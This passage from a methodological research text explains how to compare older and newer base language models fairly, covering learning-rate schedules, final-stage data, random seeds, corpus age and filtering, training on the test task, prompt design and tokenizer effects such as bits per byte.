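The next check is to follow both behaviours across model sizes and training checkpoints. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues measured how much more accurately the models multiplied numbers that were common in their training data than rare ones. This gap can't be larger than the accuracy on the common numbers, so a large gap shows that the model can multiply at least those. With four solved examples in the prompt, the 12B model's gap grew from 13 percentage points after 13,000 steps to 76 at the end of training, while the 1B model's gap stayed between 8 and 13 points throughout.

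If the control behaviour rises with model size while the behaviour under study stays near zero at every size, model weakness is a poor explanation for its absence. If both stay near zero until the largest model and then start to rise, the smaller models were probably too weak to show either. Comparing checkpoints can show the same thing within one model. Pythia's checkpoints make this easy, and Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes frequent early checkpoints for that newer model.

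The floor also depends on the prompt. At the end of training, Pythia-2.8B had a gap of 4 points without examples and about 66 with four examples. A researcher who tested it only without examples could easily have concluded that it couldn't multiply. Researchers should therefore give old base models a few demonstrations before deciding that they lack an ability, provided that the demonstrations don't reveal the behaviour being tested.

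Incoherent answers need their own category. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts each, an old model produces 50 refusals, 250 ordinary answers and 700 nonsensical ones, while a new model produces 170, 680 and 150. The overall refusal rates of 5% and 17% suggest a large difference between the models, but the rates among coherent replies are 17% and 20%, which suggests they differ very little.

Neither pair of figures is right by itself. The old model's 300 coherent replies may have come from the simplest prompts, where refusals may be more or less common. A more capable version could have refused anywhere from 50 to 750 of the 1,000 requests, depending on how many of the 700 nonsense replies would have become refusals. Researchers should report all three categories and repeat the comparison on prompts that both models answer coherently. When most replies are nonsense, it is better to find a stronger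 control.

### The learning-rate schedule

Two models with the same size, compute and training text can still differ because their developers trained them differently. One of the more important choices is the learning rate, which sets how far the optimisation procedure moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it quickly to a peak and then lower it gradually, so that the parameters, which keep fluctuating slightly while the steps are large, can settle as the steps shrink.

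The peak learning rate seems to matter little once training is complete. Walsh and colleagues trained the 7B version of OLMo 2 at four different peaks, the highest four times the lowest. While the rate was high, which peak did best depended on when they compared them, and in one case the order reversed only after more than 200 billion tokens. But after they lowered each rate to zero over a further 50 billion tokens, the average scores on nine tests were all between 62.5% and 64.1%.

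Whether the learning rate has come down matters much more. In another experiment, Walsh and colleagues took a 7B checkpoint that had trained on 4 trillion tokens and lowered its learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens of the same kind of text. Its average score on multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6% to 74.0%. The extra text was only about 1% of the total, so most of the gain probably came from the lower rate.

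A checkpoint from the middle of training therefore understates what its model would do if training were scheduled to end there. This can skew comparisons that give a modern model the same amount of text as an old one. OLMo 2 1B and Pythia both trained in batches of 2,097,152 tokens, so after 140,000 steps each had processed about 294 billion. Ai2 published the OLMo checkpoint from exactly that step, but comparing it with Pythia-1B would put OLMo at a disadvantage. Pythia's learning rate was by then close to its minimum, a tenth of the peak, while OLMo's was still at about 99% of its peak because its schedule was meant for 5 trillion tokens.

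*Model Card for OLMo-2-1B-7x* describes a less well-known model that avoids this. Researchers made it by taking OLMo 2 1B after 90,000 steps and lowering its learning rate to zero over another 10,000. It was trained on about 210 billion tokens in all, using roughly $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, against $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ for the finished Pythia-1B. The two models have the same depth and width, and both had their learning rates lowered by the end of training. They still differ in data, tokenizer and details of architecture, but their size and training length are unusually close for a comparison between an old and a new corpus. Researchers who use the model should confirm what text the last 10,000 steps contained.

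### Final training on selected data

Many developers now lower the learning rate while the model trains on specially chosen text, so the effects of the schedule and the text are hard to separate. In an extreme case, OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, after training on 4 trillion tokens. It then trained on 50 billion selected tokens, about 1% of the total, and scored 44.3%. Its average over ten tests rose from 31.9% to 43.7%.

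The selected text came from a collection that Walsh and colleagues call Dolmino. It includes high-quality web pages, academic papers, synthetic mathematics, a September 2024 copy of Stack Exchange and FLAN, a large set of language tasks rewritten as instructions. The finished base model was therefore trained on instruction data near the end, when such data is likely to have the most influence. Comparing it with Pythia would test the effect of this final stage as much as the effect of chatbot text accidentally present on the web. The checkpoint from just before the final stage is a better choice for studying that chatbot text, even though its learning rate was still about a fifth of its peak.

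Smaller models gain more from such a stage. The average score rose by 37% in relative terms for the 1B model and by 16% for the 13B model. Walsh and colleagues suggest that below a certain size, a model may need training on particular tasks during pretraining to beat chance on the harder tests. The capability floor therefore depends partly on the recipe, so two models with the same number of parameters and almost the same compute can be on opposite sides of it.

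### Context length, precision and interrupted runs

A model's context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens for Pythia and 4,096 for OLMo 2. A long conversation with several worked examples could fit in OLMo 2's context but not in Pythia's, and the software may cut off the beginning without warning. Keeping the combined length of the prompt and reply below 2,048 tokens avoids this problem.

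Numerical precision is usually a smaller concern. EleutherAI trained most of the Pythia models in fp16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent very large values. According to project notes reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the 1B model's loss rose suddenly late in training and did not recover, so EleutherAI used bf16 instead, which covers a much wider range with fewer exact digits. If the 1B model departs from the trend across sizes, the format may be one reason. Precision is easier to control during testing, when researchers should run both models in the same format.

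Even the *Pythia* models are less uniform than they were designed to be. According to an unofficial guide to the released files, the 6.9B and 12B models started from a different kind of random initialisation because their configuration files left out a value. A sudden change in behaviour between 2.8B and 6.9B could therefore have a cause other than size.

Some evidence suggests that such details matter little for ordinary test scores. EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia family to remove inconsistencies in batch size and final learning rate, and EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B* model card reports no difference in benchmark performance between the old and new versions. Pythia also performs much like OPT at equal sizes, even though its layers are arranged differently, in a way that other researchers had expected to make small models worse. These results cover only standard tests, and a rare behaviour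 might be more sensitive to such details.

Training was less smooth for the largest old models. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures during the two months they trained OPT-175B. The loss also diverged several times, and they recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. These improvised changes produced a schedule that no later model shares. BLOOM's developers handled similar problems by going back and skipping the text that had caused them, which left small, undocumented differences in what each BLOOM model was trained on. The smaller versions of OPT are a safer choice for careful comparisons.

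### Random seeds

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models. EleutherAI trained each Pythia model once because Biderman and colleagues estimated that training each with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) later filled part of this gap in *PolyPythias*. They trained five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each, which makes ten runs per size including the originals. Training mostly followed the same course across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. A researcher who used one of those as a control could draw the wrong conclusion about the corpus.

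These models make it possible to measure how much a behaviour varies by chance. For example, a behaviour might appear in about 20% of replies, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds. With 1,000 prompts per model, the ordinary sampling error is another 1.3 points. The standard error of a difference between two models is then

$$\sqrt{2 \times (3^2 + 1.3^2)} \approx 4.6,$$

so a gap of less than about 9 points could easily be chance. A researcher who ignored the seeds would calculate a standard error of 1.8 and treat a 6-point gap as firm evidence. Using a million prompts would barely help, because the variation between seeds would remain.

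Nobody has ten versions of Pythia-12B or LLaMA 1, so researchers have to estimate how much versions of a larger model would vary from how much versions of smaller ones do. The larger models may vary by a different amount, especially in a behaviour that is just beginning to appear. Pythia has two versions at each size, one trained with near-duplicate text and one without. Comparing them offers a rough check, since a difference between them probably has little to do with assistants.

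### From small old models to frontier models

Even the largest Pythia model, Pythia-12B, is tiny by current standards. Google's PaLM, from 2022, was trained with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, over a hundred times as much as Pythia-12B. Šekrst, whose models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Šekrst also notes that companies give their leading assistants far more post-training than OLMo received.

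Positive results carry over to larger models better than negative ones. If Pythia-12B shows a behaviour, human writing was enough to produce it, and a larger model trained on the same writing could probably learn it too. The exception is a behaviour caused by a model's limited ability, such as repeating the user's words because it can't produce a better reply. Comparing model sizes helps to tell the two apart. A behaviour that becomes more common from 1B to 12B is more likely to persist in larger models than one that becomes less common.

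Researchers can test such a trend by fitting it to the Pythia models up to 6.9B and predicting the result for 12B. They can also check it against GPT-NeoX-20B. If the trend fails to predict the result for a model nearly twice as large, it can't be relied on for one trained with a hundred times the compute.

The size of an effect carries over less well. In Biderman and colleagues' experiment, swapping pronouns changed measured bias more in the larger Pythia models. At 6.9B, it turned a preference for stereotypes into a preference against them. Larger models may also respond more strongly to assistant text, so an experiment on a small model could underestimate the text's effect on a frontier model. A small model's failure to learn from a few thousand chatbot conversations is therefore poor evidence that a large model would learn nothing from them.

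## Allowing for data quality, subject mix and the age of the text

Two models can match in size, compute and training recipe and still behave differently because the human-written text in their corpora differs. An old corpus lacks recent topics, and it usually has a different mix of subjects and cruder filtering than a new one. Several groups have varied these properties one at a time, and their results give a rough idea of how large a gap the properties can produce without assistant text.

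### The age of the text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, filtering and sources of the text. To study age, they built four versions of the web corpus C4 from Common Crawl, discarding everything the crawler had fetched after 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and trained one model on each. Even the newest version ends about a month after ChatGPT's release, so it can contain very little assistant text, and the experiment in effect compares text of different ages within the pre-ChatGPT era.

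They tested the models on five tasks whose examples have dates: identifying the source of a news article, summarising news, guessing a Twitter user's political affiliation, classifying names in tweets and sorting academic papers by topic. For each task, they fine-tuned every model separately on examples from each period, then tested it on examples from every year.

Write $S(p, f, e)$ for the score of a model pretrained on version $p$, fine-tuned on examples from year $f$ and tested on examples from year $e$. Let $p^*$ be the version closest in date to the test. With $f$ and $e$ held fixed, Longpre and colleagues' measure comes down to

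$$D(p) = \big[S(p^*, f, e) - S(p, f, e)\big] \times \operatorname{sign}(p - e).$$

The bracketed term is the loss from pretraining on text of the wrong age. The sign makes this loss positive when the pretraining text is newer than the test and negative when it is older. The slope of a line fitted to $D$ against $p - e$ is therefore the average loss per year of mismatch.

For example, after fine-tuning on news articles from 2016, the four models identified the source of other 2016 articles with 87.6%, 89.6%, 84.8% and 86.1% accuracy, from the oldest pretraining corpus to the newest. The model pretrained on the 2016 corpus did best. The values of $D$ are −2.0, 0, 4.8 and 3.5 at distances of −3, 0, 3 and 6 years, and a line through them rises by about 0.7 points a year. Fine-tuning all four models on 2016 news therefore did not remove the effect of pretraining on text from other years.

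The table gives the average loss per year for the main models and for much smaller ones with 20 million parameters. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy, except for summaries, where they are in points on a scale of overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | 1.5B parameters | 20M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Source of news articles | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| News summaries | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Political affiliation | 0.28 | 0.50 |
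| Names in tweets | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Topics of papers | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.08 |

If scores fall steadily as the training text ages, a 1.5B model trained on text from 2020 would score about 2 points lower on material from 2025 than one trained on text from 2025, and nearly 4 points lower on news summaries. That is too little to explain a 40-point gap in how often two models follow requests, but could account for a gap of a few points.

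The small models showed no clear effect on average. Longpre and colleagues suggest that they may lack the capacity to use such subtle information. If so, age matters more for LLaMA 1 65B than for the smallest Pythia models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. All five tasks passed a significance test at 1.5 billion parameters, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the many scores came from only four pretraining runs, and nobody repeated those runs with other seeds. In the example above, the 2022 corpus also did better on 2016 news than the 2019 corpus did, which we wouldn't expect if age had a steady effect.

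Performance also drops when the test is older than the pretraining text. The model with text up to 2022 did worse than earlier ones on material from the Obama years. The drop was steeper when the test was newer than the pretraining text, so a test full of recent topics will make an old control look worse than it is. A test from 2012 will do the same to a new model, but to a lesser extent.

Human writing on the web also changed in tone before ChatGPT. Longpre and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over the four corpora and found that the later ones were slightly less toxic and more positive in sentiment. A newer base model may therefore sound friendlier than an older one because of changes in the human writing it was trained on.

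### Filters and sources

Longpre and colleagues scored the pages of C4 for quality with a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model. It rates a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of the text raised the average score on question answering by 2.5%, while removing 54% raised it by only 0.7%. The lighter filter raised scores most on biomedical and academic questions, by about 6% each, but lowered the score on questions about books by 2.2%, even though the classifier favours text that resembles books.

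They also tried filters for toxic text. The strictest one removed 39% of C4 and lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced less toxic writing but were also worse at recognising it. The quality filter made models produce more toxic writing and recognise it better. So a developer can change how politely a base model writes just by choosing which human-written pages to keep.

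The Pile's sources are labelled, so Longpre and colleagues could use it to test the effect of subject mix. They sorted the sources into nine groups and trained nine models, each without one group. They then fine-tuned the models on one set of questions and tested them on 27 other sets. Leaving out the Common Crawl pages, which make up 27% of the corpus, lowered the average score by 4.8%. Leaving out the books, which make up only 7%, lowered it by 2.7%. Leaving out the biomedical papers lowered the score on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

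The model without academic papers scored 2.2% higher on academic questions, while the one without Common Crawl scored 5.9% lower on them. Longpre and colleagues think web pages and books already cover most of the material in those questions. A researcher therefore can't tell from a list of sources which subjects an old model will be weak in, and has to test the model.

The results on toxic writing are the most relevant to studies of assistants, because Longpre and colleagues measured it on the base models without fine-tuning. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts for which any continuation was toxic. On harmless prompts, the rate was 45.4% for the full Pile, 42.1% without OpenWebText2 and 49.4% without Wikipedia. Removing Wikipedia, which makes up only about 2% of the corpus, thus raised the rate by 4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the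 difference may be chance. Still, a base model's manner can change this much without assistant text.

### Several corpora under one recipe

Comparing the Pythia models with a recent family mixes the effect of the corpus with the effects of everything else. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-sci-ref 0.01*, isolate the corpus by training models on eight datasets with the same architecture, tokenizer and recipe. The datasets include C4, the Pile, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC-HQ, a recent web corpus with a large share of synthetic text. The models have between 130 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 1 trillion tokens. (DataDecide, a similar collection, stops at 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.)

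The 1.7B models trained on 300 billion tokens of either C4 or FineWeb-Edu had almost the same average over eight tests, 54.8% and 54.9% respectively. But the FineWeb-Edu model led by 10 points on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, and by 8 on the easier half. The C4 model led by 7 points on predicting the last word of a passage and by 5 on choosing the likeliest ending to a short text. Matching these models on average score would make the corpora look equally good, even though FineWeb-Edu is better for science questions and C4 is better for continuing stories.

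How far the Pile lags behind newer corpora depends on the test. Averaged over eleven tests, the top three corpora were Nemotron-CC-HQ, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and the gaps between corpora widened as the models grew. On MMLU, however, 1.7B models trained for 300 billion tokens on the Pile, C4, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline all scored about the same, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Only Nemotron-CC-HQ did much better. The model trained on it reached 50% after a trillion tokens, about 25 points above the Pile model, which had less than a third of the training.

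Nezhurina and colleagues trained 1.7B models on 1 trillion tokens of the three best corpora. The table's last column averages the nine tests other than MMLU and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test.

| Corpus | All eleven tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 66% | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 57% | 24% | 19% | 65% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 56% | 26% | 20% | 64% |

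Nemotron-CC-HQ leads DCLM-Baseline by an average of about 8 points across all eleven tests, but by less than 3 without MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which account for about three quarters of the total difference. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC-HQ, which contains many instruction-style samples and so teaches the model to handle multiple-choice questions.

Their own results make it doubtful that, as they also claim, base training can give this ability only when the corpus includes instruction-like samples. An earlier model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained mainly on DCLM for 4 trillion tokens, scored 47% on MMLU and 62% on CommonsenseQA. Its developers also used selected mathematics and code, so longer training may not fully explain these scores. But the result suggests that a 1.7B model at chance after 1 trillion tokens may just need more training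 or different human text.

The balance of languages also matters. EuroLLM-1.7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens, about half of them English, with FineWeb-Edu as a core part of the data. It averaged 52% on the eleven English tests, while Nezhurina and colleagues' model averaged 55% after only 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The training recipes also differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the other languages, but BLOOM is likely to have a similar handicap as an English control.

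All of these models are public, and they use the same tokenizer as Pythia. A researcher who finds a gap between Pythia-1.4B and a recent model can therefore run the same test on the models that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on C4 and the Pile. Both corpora predate ChatGPT, and the two models differ only in their training text, so the gap between them shows how much the choice of human text alone can affect the result.

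### Training on the test task

Some differences between old and new corpora come from developers preparing their models for particular kinds of test, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. This differs from test-set leakage because the model may never train on a question from the test. A developer might instead add other multiple-choice questions, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mixture of sources that gives the best test scores.

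Their regression of test scores on training compute, described earlier, splits 56 models into those from before and after November 2023. They chose that date because developers began to report such practices in late 2023. The developers of Qwen 1.5, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly based on test results.

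Most developers don't publish their corpora, so nobody can measure how much practice material each model was trained on. The extra training described earlier gets around this by giving every model so much of it that earlier differences should stop mattering. Each model was trained for three passes over about 30 million tokens of practice questions for MMLU and 200 million for GSM8K.

They then repeated the regression. The table gives the newer models' lead at equal compute, in percentage points, before and after this extra training. In the second column, only the size of the gap is certain, and either group may be ahead.

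| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On ARC and HellaSwag in their usual form, without lettered answers, the old and new models were about equal, with gaps of 0.1 and 1.2 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers under letters and asked for a letter, the newer models led by more than 11 points. As with MMLU, the gap came from the form of the test, and practice on other questions in that form removed it.

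The correction worked less well for MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, where the remaining gaps are statistically significant. The practice material may have been too different from these tests. MMLU Pro offers ten answers per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four answers per question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after the extra training and was no longer significant.

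The experiment on the older models alone also tested the method. The copies with extra training led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups had further practice, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test. So the method can remove an advantage that comes from practice.

Newer models may score higher because of compute, practice or other changes, such as better data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that practice adds 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and that the other changes add −0.4 and 0.0. The GSM8K estimate for other changes has a standard error of 3.2 points, so they could still add about 6 points there. The estimates also assume that, after the extra training, more practice would not have helped any of the models.

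Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also divided the models into those trained mainly on English and those trained on English and Chinese. The second group led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after the extra training. This supports their method, as they say, but it also shows that grouping models by something other than date can reveal a similar gap. Developers of the bilingual models in the sample may have used more instruction data. If a study reports that models from after 2022 behave differently, a researcher should divide the same models by country, company or language before attributing the difference to date.

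### When equal training helps and when it hides the effect

A study of assistants could apply the same correction by training the old and new base models on the same examples and then comparing them. Whether this makes sense depends on what the models learn from the examples.

Suppose an old model refuses 4% of dangerous requests and a new one refuses 30%. The old model often replies to a request with more requests, because few of the pages in its corpus pair a bare request with a reply. A researcher could teach both models the question-and-answer format, without teaching either to refuse, by fine-tuning them on a few thousand harmless questions and answers that people wrote before 2022. If the old model then answers nearly every harmless question but refuses only 6% of the dangerous requests, against 28% for the new one, an unfamiliar format can't explain much of the gap.

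Even this has a drawback, since a model that practises answering every question may learn never to refuse. Training in small steps and testing both models after each one is safer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for MMLU, testing their older models after 6,400, 16,000 and 64,000 practice examples. In a study of refusals, the useful point for comparison is after the old model has started to reply properly and before either model starts to refuse less.

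Suppose the researcher trains both models on conversations with a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. Both may then refuse 95% of such requests. The original gap would be gone, but that wouldn't show whether assistant text had caused it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues equalised exposure to the test task because it was a nuisance in their comparison. Here, exposure to assistant text is the cause under study, so equalising it removes the effect along with the confounds.

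Training of this kind can still show whether the old model had the necessary ability. If it refuses as reliably as the new one after the same few thousand conversations, it was able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and a capability floor is unlikely to explain its low initial score. Practice can lower that floor considerably. Among the older models, the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise above chance fell from $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP after training on 64,000 examples, which is roughly the difference between Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-410M. Many models that seemed too weak for the test had therefore only lacked practice with its format.

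It also shows whether the pretraining data still matters once a developer has turned the model into an assistant. Longpre and colleagues' results on age are a reason not to assume that later training removes such differences.

Instruction following is the hardest case because the format and the behaviour are nearly the same. Almost any set of questions and answers teaches a model to reply to requests, so giving the models the same training removes most of the difference the researcher wants to measure. In this case, it is better to use the base models without further training and vary the prompt.

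Suitable training data may also be hard to find. In the first version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that task data can be expensive or unavailable, and that private data held by only one developer would be difficult to correct for. Multiple-choice questions are plentiful, but human-written replies that show an assistant's patience without its stock phrases are much rarer. A researcher who asks a chatbot to write them exposes the old model to the chatbot text it had been free of.

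### Splitting the tests by date

Researchers can divide the tests, instead of the models, into old and new. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) did this before Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work. It covered 12 models, including OPT, BLOOM, LLaMA 1 and several versions of GPT-3, and compared each model's results on datasets released before and after the model's developer stopped collecting training data.

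Li and Flanigan tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, giving 192 pairs of model and dataset. In 136 of these pairs, the dataset was older than the model's training data. Models beat a program that always gives the most common answer significantly more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan conclude that many models had probably trained on examples of those tasks, so the models' success without any examples in the prompt was less impressive than it seemed.

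In this design, each model serves as its own control, so size, tokenizer and training recipe can't explain why it does better on one group of datasets. The newer datasets might be harder, but Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of smaller models fine-tuned on it. They still say that comparisons by date are likely to catch a real effect but also likely to raise false alarms, and they supported theirs by searching training data and trying to make models reproduce task examples.

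Longpre and colleagues' experiment points to another possible false alarm. A dataset released after a model's data cutoff often concerns newer events and uses newer vocabulary, and a model does slightly worse on such material even if it was never trained on the older tasks. Li and Flanigan's check doesn't rule this out, because the smaller models were fine-tuned on each dataset and could learn its vocabulary from the training examples.

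A study of assistants can use the same design, with two sets of prompts that differ only in the period they ask about. If a new model refuses 30% of requests about subjects from the 2010s and 31% of those about 2025, recent topics aren't causing its refusals.

### Choosing prompts and reporting results

The simplest way to limit the effect of age is to use topics that predate both corpora. For a comparison between Pythia and a 2025 model, that means topics from no later than early 2020. A question about the side effects of the measles vaccine works for both, while one about COVID-19 vaccines puts Pythia at a disadvantage unrelated to assistants. Prompts should also avoid the word "ChatGPT", the word "prompt" in its modern sense, and products or politicians that became well known after that date.

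Going too far back creates the reverse problem, since new models do a little worse on old material. Subjects that hardly change, such as cooking, arithmetic and quarrels between neighbours, avoid both problems. If the study needs topics tied to particular years, the researcher can record a year for each prompt and plot the gap between the models against it. If the gap is 25 points for topics from 2005, 2012 and 2019 alike, the age of the text is unlikely to be the cause, but if it grows from 5 points to 25 over those years, age probably explains part of it.

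Neutral prompts show whether the old model can write about the subject at all. For every request that might bring out the behaviour, the researcher writes another on the same subject, of about the same length, that shouldn't. For example, a request for help picking a neighbour's lock could be paired with one about oiling a stiff lock. If the old model writes sensibly about oiling locks but not about picking them, its corpus probably isn't the problem. If it produces nonsense for both, the pair can't be used to measure refusals, and the researcher counts it separately.

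Neutral prompts can also be used to detect differences in general manner. Suppose a new model apologises in 40% of its replies to dangerous requests and an old one in 10%. If the rates for neutral requests are 32% and 4%, most of the 30-point gap is unrelated to danger. The new model apologises more in general, perhaps because its corpus includes more customer service pages.

Finally, researchers should report results for each subject and add the average only as a supplement, because the average can depend mainly on the mix of prompts they wrote. Suppose the new model leads by 30 points on household questions and has no lead on medical ones. Its average lead is 24 points if 80% of the test questions are household ones, but 6 points if only 20% are.

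The pattern across subjects can also help explain a lead. The Pile contains a great deal of biomedical writing and relatively little everyday advice, so a lead only on household questions could come from the mix of human text. A lead of similar size in medicine, law, programming and cooking is harder to explain that way, because no single gap in the old corpus would affect all four. With 50 prompts per subject, though, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a researcher who looks at ten subjects will find some large differences by chance. A few broad subjects, chosen before testing and with several hundred prompts each, are more informative than many narrow ones.

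## Allowing for tokenizer and prompt format

Differences in tokenizer and prompt format can also produce a gap unrelated to assistant text, but researchers can reduce both problems without training a new model.

### How a tokenizer splits text

Developers build most tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. It starts with a vocabulary of single bytes (an English letter takes one). It then finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. For example, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which then merges with "e" to form "the". Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces.

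Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries, Pythia's about 50,000 and OLMo 2's about 100,000. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, so a page takes fewer of them, and each is harder to predict because it covers more text.

Losses per token aren't comparable across tokenizers. A model that predicts one letter at a time is an extreme case. After "Washingto" the next letter is almost certain, and many easy predictions like this lower its average loss, even if it is no better than other models at predicting whole words.

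### Bits per byte

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. Suppose a text has $B$ bytes, the tokenizer splits it into $N$ tokens, and the model's average loss is $\ell$ nats per token (the nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The total loss is $N\ell$ nats. One bit equals $\ln 2$ nats, or about 0.693, so

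$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N\ell}{B \ln 2} = \frac{\ell}{(B/N)\ln 2},$$

where $B/N$ is the average number of bytes per token.

In an invented example, an old model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and averages 4.4 bytes per token, while a new model has a loss of 1.9 nats and averages 4.0 bytes. The new model has the lower loss per token, but the old one has the lower loss per byte, at 2.0/(4.4 × 0.693) = 0.66 bits compared with 1.9/(4.0 × 0.693) = 0.69 bits.

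*Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to 18,523 documents that Ai2 held out when training OLMo 3. Some come from the Pile and C4, so an old model may have trained on them.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this isn't quite true. An untrained model gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so every token costs $\log_2 V$ bits. Its bits per byte are then

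$$\frac{N}{B}\log_2 V.$$

Enlarging the vocabulary raises $\log_2 V$ but lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two changes don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 entries, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training; one of them allows tokens to span several words. Developers derive the vocabulary from real text, so even random tokens resemble English more than random bytes do, which gives an untrained model a head start.

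Training reduces the importance of this head start, but you can't simply subtract it from a trained model's score. *Paloma* (2023) points out another bias. A model can produce the same sentence through several token sequences, but the usual calculation counts only the standard one, which slightly overstates the loss.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested whether fewer bits per byte mean better performance. They used models that Meister (2026) trained for *TokEval*, which share the same 24-layer network and saw the same documents in the same order, but use different tokenizers. Across 85 tokenizers, the correlation between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30; a strong relationship would be close to −1. But these models had almost the same training, and their benchmark scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs would. Bits per byte could still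 be a good guide to large differences, such as those between a 1B and a 12B model, but a difference as small as 0.66 against 0.69 bits per byte doesn't justify calling one model better.

*Paloma* recommends using one vocabulary for all models where possible. Researchers who use existing models can sometimes do this by choosing a pair with the same tokenizer, such as LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, or Pythia and one of the models that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on newer corpora.

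### Numbers, code and the end of a prompt

Tokenizers differ most on text that isn't ordinary prose. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) notes that LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use groups of up to three. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7". Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when commas forced the grouping to start from the right, as in 1,337. Meister puts the difference in accuracy at about 20%. Arithmetic is therefore a poor way to match models with different tokenizers on general ability, unless the numbers are very short.

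Code has a similar problem because tokenizers often merge neighbouring punctuation marks. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of punctuation marks in Python end inside a longer token under OLMo 2's tokenizer, against 25% under Gemma's. If a prompt stops after "def main()", the obvious next character is a colon. But a tokenizer that normally treats "():" as one token almost never produces "()" followed by a separate colon, so the model gives the colon a low probability.

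The same thing happens when a prompt stops in the middle of a word. After "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 1B gives "g" a probability of 0.002. The whole phrase is about 30 million times less probable when the prompt ends there than when the tokenizer encodes "processing" in one piece. The problem is no smaller in larger models.

In English prose, the most common cause is a space at the end of the prompt. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt ending in a space already contains the first character of the next token. Ending every prompt with a complete word or a colon, with no space after it, avoids this. For code, Xu and colleagues found that exact methods, which consider every token sequence compatible with the prompt, solved the problem completely on a simple copying task. Token healing, a cruder fix that removes the last token and has the model generate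 it again, had mixed results.

Chat models mostly avoid tokenization problems at the boundary between prompt and reply. *SuperBPE* (2025) explains that they separate the two with special tokens, which no ordinary token can extend across. A trailing space could therefore harm an old model that gets a plain-text prompt but not a new one that gets chat markers.

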